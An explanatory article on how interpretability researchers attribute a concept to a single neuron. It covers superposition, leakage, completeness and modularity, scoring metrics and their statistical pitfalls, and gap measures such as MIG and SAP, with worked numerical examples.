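# Attributing a Concept to a Single Neuron: How the Measures Work and Where Superposition and Leakage Break Them

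## Units, concepts and the ways a concept can be spread over a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks compute internally. One of its tasks is to attribute a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as "this text is toxic", to a single unit, which is one of the thousands of numbers inside a network. Researchers test whether the unit's value varies with the concept and whether it also varies with anything else. Several measures score this, typically by finding the unit that best predicts the concept and then correcting for how well the other units predict it.

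### Activations, concepts and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call each coordinate of a layer's output a neuron and its value on a given input the neuron's activation. A layer with *d* neurons yields *d* numbers per input, which can be pictured as a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. "Unit" is a broader term for any single number that a network computes for each input, including neurons and the outputs of a layer added to make the network easier to interpret.

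A concept is a property of the input that most humans would recognise (*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, 2024). The measures can score units against a concept only if someone has labelled a dataset for it. CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs, labels each image with its species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes the need for labels as the main limitation of the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*.

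Features are the properties a network represents, whether or not people have a word for them. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. If feature *i* has value *f*ᵢ on some input and direction *w*ᵢ, the activations are the sum *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, so a larger *f*ᵢ moves the activations further along *w*ᵢ. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a protein-folding network, which might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has described. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that a structurally well-defined unit may encode distinctions that cut across human categories. A search for "toxic" can therefore find nothing in a network that represents several neighbouring distinctions.

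Having a concept in a single unit is useful because a person can read the unit, a monitoring program can put a threshold on it, and an engineer can change it. The concept bottleneck model is designed to allow this. It first predicts a list of labelled concepts, normally with one unit each, and then predicts the final label from those units alone. If the unit for "orange feathers" is high on a bird that plainly has none, an overseer can set it to zero and let the network predict the species again. This depends on the unit carrying the concept and little else. If forty other units also carry "orange feathers", correcting one may achieve nothing, and if the unit also carries beak length, the correction disturbs that too.

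### Four arrangements

Suppose a small network processes texts and three properties matter: whether the text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, and whether it is toxic. Each is either present (1) or absent (0). The table gives the units' activations, in order, under four possible arrangements. The copied arrangement has three units, and the others have two. Values can be negative because they are taken before any ReLU.

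| The text is or has | One unit each | Copied | Rotated by 45° | Superposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| a dog | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.87 |
| French and a dog | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.5, 0.87 |
| toxic | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.87 |
| all three | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 0 |

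With one unit per concept, French and dog take up both units, so neither unit represents toxicity. In the copied arrangement, two units carry French. An engineer can read French from either one, but has to intervene on both to remove it from the network.

Neurons that represent the same feature need not be exact copies of each other. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from compressed inputs. In one network, 503 features each had a single dedicated neuron and five had two. The two neurons in each pair together separated real occurrences of the feature from interference by other features, and then recovered the feature's strength.

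The rotated arrangement holds exactly the same information as the arrangement with one unit per concept, so turning the axes back gives each concept its own unit again. French and dog still have perpendicular directions, but these now run diagonally between the two neuron axes, so each neuron responds to both concepts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this 45° turn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic neurons can be an effect of the coordinate system.

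In the superposed arrangement, three directions lie 120° apart in a plane. No choice of axes gives each direction its own neuron, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing features along directions that are not orthogonal, typically because there are more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder be able to recover the feature values to a stated accuracy, since otherwise any set of overlapping directions would qualify.

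Superposition thus makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition. Besides rotation, chance can also produce one. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activations, or noise, can then keep them there. Jermyn and colleagues varied only the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, and some of their networks came out mostly monosemantic and others mostly polysemantic, with the same final error. A neuron that fires for both French and dogs is therefore polysemantic, but a researcher has to estimate the directions of the two features to find the angle between them.

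In some representations, such as word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual dimensions. One can apply any invertible linear map to the vectors, undo it in the next layer's weights and get an identical model. But a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training, while superposition works against this alignment.

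### Why rare features can share neurons

The superposition hypothesis is that real networks store many more features than they have neurons, and that this explains their polysemantic neurons. Earlier authors had speculated about it, and compressed sensing and neuroscience have related ideas. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely.

*Toy Models of Superposition* used artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with probability *S* and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed these features into fewer numbers with a matrix, *h* = *Wx*, and rebuilt them as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *b* is a learned offset for each feature. The training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended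 on *S*. When the features were always active (*S* = 0), it represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80 per cent sparsity (*S* = 0.8) it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent (*S* = 0.9) it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

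The cost of sharing is interference. Reading along the direction of feature *i* (taken to have length one) gives

*f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ, summed over all other features *j*,

so every active feature that overlaps with *i* contaminates the reading. In the superposed column of the table each overlap *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ is −½. A text that only mentions a dog gives a French reading of −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. A French text about a dog gives 0.5 for both properties, weakened but still visible. When all three are present the contributions cancel, and no decoder can tell that text from one with none of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues work through the same geometry with red, green and blue. As long as at most two of the colours are present, the point in the plane determines the mixture uniquely.

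Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. For example, one unit can represent French and dog with opposite signs, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. If each occurs independently with probability *p*, a decoder that reads positive values as French and negative values as dog errs only when both occur, which has probability *p*². Shi and colleagues compare this with giving the unit to French alone and always answering "no dog". The total squared error is 2*p*² for the shared unit and *p* for the dedicated one, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. For properties found in one text in a hundred, sharing cuts the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

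Higher dimensions favour superposition even more, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. These results show that superposition can happen and when it helps, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

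### Leakage

Leakage is a different kind of mixing, in which a unit that designers assigned to one concept in advance carries information about something else. It usually occurs in concept bottleneck models. Training rewards such a model for getting the final label right, and a concept unit's activation can carry more than a yes or a no. The unit for "orange feathers" might output 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for another. Both values count as "yes" at a threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy does not suffer, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

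Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concept-task leakage is extra information about the final label, as with the two species. Inter-concept leakage is extra information about another concept, as when the output for "orange feathers" also shifts with the length of the beak. In both definitions, "extra" means beyond what a flawless unit would carry. If most orange-feathered birds in a dataset also have black wings, for example, a flawless unit for orange feathers will carry some information about wings because the two features are correlated in the data.

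In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode that information in the activation for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade also alters the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade's clinical meaning.

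Opinions differ on how bad each kind of leakage is. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), well-controlled leakage about the label can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues found that concept-task leakage was the greater obstacle to interpretation in most of their experiments. They note that inter-concept leakage can correct errors by giving the model a second route to the right label when it predicts a concept badly. The two positions are compatible if accuracy is judged separately from interpretability, since a second route can improve the prediction and still make the unit harder to trust.

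### Information, probes and sparse autoencoders

To state how much a unit reveals about a concept, many measures use entropy and mutual information. Entropy is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone looks at the network. For a concept *C* present in a fraction *q* of inputs it is

*H*(*C*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*),

which comes to one bit when *q* is one half and about 0.08 bits when *q* is one in a hundred. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of the unit's activation *U* reduces that uncertainty, *I*(*U*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *U*). It is zero if the activation and the concept are independent and equals the entropy if the activation settles the question. Dividing it by the entropy gives a share between 0 and 1, which allows a comparison of rare concepts with common ones. In the rotated arrangement, with French and dog independent and each present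 in half the texts, either unit alone supplies half a bit about French. The pair supplies the whole bit.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each unit's activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It can give the units any weights, so a rotation does not hinder it. A *k*-sparse probe may use only *k* units. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because it can depend on whether the probe estimates a feature's value or only detects its presence. For the single unit that holds French and dog with opposite signs, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear estimate of either feature's value explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A classifier does much better on the same unit, because the threshold *h* > ½ identifies French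 correctly except when dog is also present.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition without labels. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero for any input. It then rebuilds the original activations as a sum of learned directions weighted by the latents. If training goes well, features that shared neurons get separate latents. Each latent is also a unit and can be scored the same way as a neuron, but Shi and colleagues caution that an autoencoder can score well even when it splits one feature over several latents.

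### Completeness and modularity

Asking whether a unit stands for a concept involves two questions. Completeness is the degree to which one concept sits in one unit instead of being spread over many, and modularity is the degree to which one unit carries one concept and no other. The distinction comes from research on disentangled representations, which aims to represent the underlying causes of the data separately. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed separate criteria, including completeness, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same criteria in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* and called completeness "compactness". Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) kept that name in their review *Measuring Disentanglement*.

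The arrangements in the table differ in whether French is complete and modular. When each concept has its own unit, French is both. Copying French to a second unit makes it less complete but leaves it modular, since neither French unit responds to anything else. Rotation reduces both properties. In the superposed column, French changes only the first unit, so it is complete in that sense, but it isn't modular because the same unit also responds to dogs and toxicity. Leakage can also leave a concept complete but not modular. If a unit's activation is 1 for French plus 0.2 for a dog, a threshold of 0.5 detects French without error, but the exact value still shows whether there is a dog.

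Ridgeway and Mozer score a unit's modularity by comparing its mutual information values for all the concepts with an ideal in which all but the largest are zero. They add up the squares of the other values, divide the sum by the square of the largest times the number of other concepts, and subtract the result from one. A unit that carries information about only one concept scores 1. If toxicity is independent of the other two properties, each rotated unit carries half a bit about French, half a bit about dogs and nothing about toxicity, so it scores 1 − 0.25/(0.25 × 2) = 0.5. If French and dogs were the only concepts, the same unit would score 0.

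*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use for calling a unit "monosemantic", including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, and plays a single causal role. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper defines monosemanticity by only two conditions: the unit must map onto a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. Predicting a concept well is not enough to meet either condition.

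Not everyone regards completeness as a virtue. Ridgeway and Mozer grant that it makes a code easier to interpret, but leave it out of their definition of disentanglement. They give the example of an object's orientation. A single unit running from 0° to 360° can put two almost identical orientations at opposite ends of its range, whereas two units holding the sine and the cosine keep similar orientations close together. They also argue that redundancy gives training many equivalent solutions to find, while restricting each concept to one unit might trap training in a poor solution. Carbonneau and colleagues add that something as complex as a facial expression is unlikely to fit on one dimension.

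## Scoring every unit and choosing the best one

To find a candidate unit for a concept, researchers run labelled inputs through a network, record every unit's activation on each input, score how well each unit's activations match the labels, and keep the unit with the highest score. For sparse autoencoder latents, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists correlations, differences between class means and a separate statistical test for each latent as the usual scores. Researchers can end up with different units from the same data if they use different scores.

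### Four scores and four winners

Some scores need a threshold, above which the unit counts as firing. Let TP be the number of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires, FP the number without the concept on which it fires, FN the number with the concept on which it stays silent, and TN the number without the concept on which it stays silent. Four common scores are then:

- Accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of inputs that the unit classifies correctly at its best threshold.
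- F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out the true negatives. It is the harmonic mean of precision, TP / (TP + FP), and recall, TP / (TP + FN).
- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one input with the concept and one without in which the input with the concept has the higher activation. Ties count as half.
- Mutual information between the activation and the concept, which needs no threshold either.

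The table applies them to four units and twelve texts, of which four are toxic.

| Unit | Activations on the toxic texts | Activations on the harmless texts | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **0.83** | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | **0.73** | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | **0.84** | 0.36 |
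| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | **0.92** |

Unit A fires on half of the toxic texts and no harmless ones, which gives it the best accuracy because most of the texts are harmless. Unit B fires on every toxic text but also on three harmless ones. Unit C has no good threshold, but its activations are usually higher on toxic texts than on harmless ones. Unit D equals 1 on exactly the toxic texts, so its value fully determines whether a text is toxic, but no single threshold can separate 1 from both 0 and 2.

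Mutual information is harder to estimate for real activations than for the whole numbers in the table, because real activations rarely repeat. If every input has its own value, a naive calculation makes every unit appear to determine the concept perfectly. Researchers therefore have to group activations into bins or use some other estimator, and the result depends on how they do it.

A unit can also signal a concept through a drop in its activation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, uses 1 − AUROC for a neuron whose activations on the concept are mostly negative. Another popular score is the difference between a unit's mean activations with and without the concept, but this depends on the unit's scale. Multiplying all of C's activations by ten would multiply its score by ten without making it better at detecting toxicity. In *Finding and using interpretable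 latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the latent with the largest mean difference between two kinds of detector event was active on most events and not selective for either kind.

### Negative examples and rare concepts

The winner also depends on which inputs without the concept the researcher chooses. Suppose the first three harmless texts in the table are angry restaurant reviews. If the researcher had taken the harmless texts from an encyclopedia instead, those three would be missing and B would separate the two groups perfectly. B would then win on accuracy, F1 and AUROC and tie with D on information, even though it may detect anger instead of toxicity.

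*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how well a classifier can detect a concept using such correlated properties. The study used linear probes, which read all units, on the image network ResNet50. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", the researchers trained an ordinary probe and collected images without a horse that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the second probe's training images contained no horses, probes trained this way detected the real concepts with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. A single unit could likewise score well for "horse" by responding to stables or meadows, which also predict horses.

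The frequency of the concept in the data can change which unit scores best, even if the units' firing rates stay the same. Unit A fires on half of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, while B fires on all of the toxic texts and three eighths of the harmless ones. B has the higher accuracy only if more than 43 per cent of the texts are toxic, and the higher F1 only if more than 27 per cent are. AUROC favours B at any frequency. When one text in a hundred is toxic, fewer than three in a hundred of the texts B fires on are toxic. Many studies use equal numbers of positives and negatives, which would favour B even if the unit were meant to monitor mostly harmless text.

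Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this concern into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 metrics. Each test starts with a unit and a concept that describes it well, then corrupts the concept's labels. The missing labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positives until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should score lower in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

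Only five metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union, TP / (TP + FP + FN), always ranks units in the same order as F1. Another test used units whose concept is known, such as output neurons trained to recognise a particular class, and measured how well each metric ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0.

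| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUROC, with the unit as classifier | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts. If a concept is present in one input in a thousand, and a unit fires on all of those inputs and on equally many others, half of the unit's activations are false positives. Its AUROC is still 0.9995, almost the same as a perfect unit's, while its F1 is 0.67 instead of 1 and it accounts for 82 per cent of the concept's entropy instead of 100. A search by AUROC can therefore barely distinguish a unit for a rare concept from a unit for something twice as broad. The 18 metrics included a weighted pointwise variant of mutual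 information, which gave inconclusive results, but not mutual information itself.

### The best of thousands

A search over many units will find a good score even if none of them is related to the concept. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an unrelated unit has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the best of 10,000 independent unrelated units would typically reach about 0.86. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the best would reach only about 0.55.

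*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives error bounds for this kind of search. For a unit with a fixed threshold and *n* labelled inputs, the measured accuracy is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. When a search compares *m* candidates, dividing δ by *m* gives a bound that holds for all of them at once. The paper considers a search over concepts for a given neuron, but the same argument works for a search over units for a given concept. With 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, searching 10,000 units instead of one less than doubles the margin, from 0.014 to 0.025.

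The bound for AUROC has an extra factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator under the root, where ρ is the concept's frequency. For a concept present in one input in a hundred, the margin for 10,000 units grows to 0.26. These are worst-case figures, but AUROC also converged much more slowly than precision in Yan and colleagues' simulations with a concept present in one input in a thousand. Accuracy converged fastest, but that helps little with a concept this rare, because a unit that never fires already has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

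The simplest protection is to choose the unit on one part of the data and report its score on another. In the neutrino model, one latent had an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used for discovery and 0.840 on held-out data, so its score was not a product of the search. Held-out data does not remove correlated properties, because both parts of the data contain them. The same study therefore compared events matched on nuisance variables, and three other promising latents failed this test. The study could not match events on one variable, the count of detector pulses, because that count almost determined an event's class.

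A null distribution shows the scores to expect when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect in the language model BERT with random weights. Many of the model's internal components correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

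To correct for this, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on *B* null models and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

The real score for a single-unit measure is the maximum from a search, so each null score should also be the best score from a complete search. *Induction Meets Biology* applies the same logic when it gives each neuron its best-matching concept. It repeats the procedure with randomly sampled tokens in place of each concept and again records the highest AUROC.

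The null model has to fit the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether the unit is associated with the concept, while randomising the weights tests whether training contributed to that association. The second test can be much harder to pass. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a text contains.

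*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) instead uses deliberately meaningless units, including random directions and latents that almost never fire. All 16 failed its test, which scores a latent by the enrichment of a word among its activations. The paper calls this set limited because even the null that was a noisy copy of a real latent kept little of the original's enrichment.

Many units can pass such a test. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 latents for sentiment using knockoffs, which compare each latent with a synthetic counterpart that has similar correlations but no information of its own about the label. The method selected 129 latents, with the expected share of false discoveries held to 10 per cent.

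### A search for grandmother cells

Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Their method scores each pair of neuron and concept and tests whether the findings could be due to chance.

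They first calculate the mutual information between every neuron and every concept. For neuron *i* and concept *j*, *p*ₜₐᵢₗ is the fraction of all *N* neurons that have at least as much information about *j* as neuron *i* does. The best neuron has *p*ₜₐᵢₗ = 1/*N*. They then define

surprisal(*i*, *j*) = −ln *p*ₜₐᵢₗ(*i*, *j*)

selectivity(*i*, *j*) = surprisal(*i*, *j*) / Σ surprisal(*i*, *c*), summed over all *C* concepts *c*.

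Surprisal is high if the neuron ranks near the top for the concept. Selectivity is close to 1 if the neuron ranks near the top for this concept and near the bottom for all others, so it measures modularity. Both use only ranks, so a neuron can have the maximum surprisal for a concept even when every neuron carries very little information about it.

The null hypothesis is that no neuron has a preference for any concept. If the scores are also independent, *p*ₜₐᵢₗ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in a large network, and surprisal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Selectivity then follows a Beta(1, *C* − 1) distribution, so the probability of a value of at least *s* is (1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1). The combined *p*-value takes the smaller of the two probabilities and multiplies it by 2*NC*, because there are two tests for each of *NC* pairs:

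*p* = min(1, 2*NC* · min(*p*ₜₐᵢₗ, (1 − selectivity)^(*C* − 1))).

Since *p*ₜₐᵢₗ is at least 1/*N*, multiplying it by 2*NC* gives at least 2*C*. Surprisal can therefore never be significant by itself, and the authors acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

The data came from emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. TabPFN predicted four outcomes from information available at triage, with test AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.88. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, from 24 broad chapters to 5,684 specific diagnoses. The network has 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of its 12 layers. For each outcome, Knauer and Rodner scored every pair of neuron and concept, rescaled surprisal and selectivity to the same range, and chose the pair with the highest sum.

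| Predicted outcome | Neuron and layer | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Rank among neurons | Selectivity | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
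| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant. Based on the ranks, which follow from the surprisals, only one of the chosen neurons had more information about its diagnosis than any other neuron did, and it had the lowest selectivity. For neuron 113, the surprisals for all other diagnoses add up to only about 2.3, whereas a neuron with random ranks would average about 1 per diagnosis. Much of its high selectivity therefore comes from how little information it has about the other diagnoses compared with the rest of the network.

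The authors call this the first evidence of moderately selective neurons in such a model, but report that most neurons were neither salient nor selective. No neuron's selectivity exceeded 0.73, so they found no grandmother cells. They also note that the null distributions hold only for large networks and assume independence, although neurons in a layer depend on one another and diagnostic codes form a hierarchy. They add that selectivity is measured only against the listed concepts and tends to be higher when the list is short.

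They report that their search outperformed two methods that choose neurons with linear classifiers. That comparison is weak evidence because the search ranks every pair by the same two scores used for the comparison, so no other way of choosing from those pairs could have beaten it.

### Comparing rankings without a right answer

For most concepts in most networks, nobody knows which unit is correct, so we can't directly test which score ranks units best. A common substitute is to train a classifier on the top-ranked units and measure its accuracy. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) showed why high accuracy is weak evidence of a good ranking. For parts of speech in BERT, the top 100 neurons from four ranking methods gave accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent, but 100 randomly chosen neurons gave 92 per cent. The test also favours methods that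 rank units with a similar classifier.

Fan and colleagues proposed voting instead, hypothesizing that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared six methods: the difference in means, intersection over union, three linear classifiers with different penalties on their weights, and a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations. One of their measures is the average overlap between a method's list of neurons and each of the other methods' lists, where overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Another measure, based on the Borda count used in some elections, gives more weight to neurons near the top of a list.

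The difference in means agreed best with the other methods. It shared up to 66 per cent of its top neurons with one of the linear classifiers, but its average overlap with all the methods was only 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a random list. Its overlap with intersection over union was at most 30 per cent, even though both work directly from activations. Fan and colleagues point out that similar methods can outscore a better one by agreeing with each other, and that a method which finds valid but different neurons will score badly.

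Agreement also doesn't prove quality. The difference in means won this vote but failed Oikarinen and colleagues' missing labels test, while intersection over union did worse in the vote but passed both tests. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looks for emotion-sensitive neurons in a vision-language model and combines several rankings by Borda count. It still treats disagreement between the rankings as informative, because each score captures a different sense in which a neuron can be sensitive.

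Some of the disagreement comes from whether a method scores units separately or together. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, searched 9,216 neurons for those that distinguish AI-generated from human text, for six text generators. They selected neurons either by individual AUROC or with a joint linear classifier whose penalty sets most weights to zero. The two selections overlapped by only 0.05 to 0.19. The joint method's selections from different samples of the data overlapped by 0.67 to 0.76, so its instability alone does not explain the low overlap between the two methods.

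Ranking neurons individually can select two that carry the same information, while a joint classifier gains little from the second. For one generator, individual AUROC selected 784 neurons and the joint method selected 61, but keeping only the 61 preserved more of the detector's accuracy than keeping only the 784. For another generator, the individual ranking did better with fewer neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that ranking autoencoder latents by individual F1 came close to a brute-force search over combinations, although it needed more latents to reach its best score.

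## Subtracting the second-best unit

Gap measures subtract the second-best unit's score from the best unit's. A concept therefore scores high only if one unit predicts it much better than any other unit does, which the best unit's score alone doesn't show. This makes them measures of completeness. They come from research on disentangled representations, where a network typically has about ten units of interest instead of thousands and researchers know exactly which factors generated each image.

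### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) to compare variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Several groups had altered the training so that each number would correspond to one factor, such as an object's size or position, and needed a way to tell which version came closest. Earlier scores involved training a classifier, so the result depended on the classifier's settings.

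The calculation has five steps:

1. Calculate the mutual information between every unit and every concept. This gives a matrix with one row per unit and one column per concept.
2. Find the largest and second-largest values in each column.
3. Subtract the second-largest from the largest.
4. Divide the difference by the concept's entropy.
5. Average the results over all concepts.

In symbols, for *K* concepts,

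MIG = (1/*K*) Σ [*I*(best unit; *C*ₖ) − *I*(second-best unit; *C*ₖ)] / *H*(*C*ₖ), summed over all concepts *C*ₖ.

Suppose half of all texts are in French, a quarter mention a dog and a tenth are toxic. A network with four units might produce this matrix, in bits:

| | French | Dog | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Unit 2 | 0.10 | **0.45** | **0.03** |
| Unit 3 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
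| Unit 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Largest minus second-largest | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Entropy of the concept | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Gap divided by entropy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The average of the last row is 0.46, which is the network's MIG. Dividing by the entropy matters most for toxicity, where the best unit carries only 0.30 bits out of a possible 0.47. Dog scores low because units 2 and 3 carry almost the same amount of information about it. The average hides this difference between the concepts, so anyone attributing a particular concept to a unit should look at that concept's own gap.

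Chen and colleagues considered averaging the best unit's share of the entropy without the subtraction, which would give 0.66 here. They kept the subtraction to guard against two cases. First, the factors may be rotated relative to the units, so that several units carry information about the same factor. In the earlier rotated arrangement, both units carry half a bit about French, so the gap is 0. Second, another unit may repeat what the best unit already carries. The subtraction lowers the score for this repetition, which they regarded as unnecessary.

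### The same idea with predictive accuracy

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) had already proposed a similar measure, the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. Its matrix holds predictive scores instead of mutual information. For a continuous factor, the entry is *R*², the share of the factor's variance that a linear fit on one unit explains. For a categorical factor, it is the balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of the best thresholds on that unit. SAP then subtracts the second-highest entry for each factor from the highest and averages the differences, without dividing by entropy.

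SAP's scale is awkward for yes-or-no concepts. A perfect unit has a balanced accuracy of 1 and an unrelated unit has about 0.5, so the gap is about 0.5. But Kumar and colleagues assign a score of 0 to any unit whose activation hardly varies. If the activations of all the other units hardly vary, the same perfect unit has a gap of 1.

Using *R*² causes a larger problem. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives an example with two independent factors, each between −1 and 1, and a network with two units, each equal to the fifteenth power of a different factor. Each unit determines its factor exactly and carries no information about the other, but SAP is only 0.32 because a straight line fits the relation badly. Mutual information does not change under an invertible transformation like this, so MIG should be 1.

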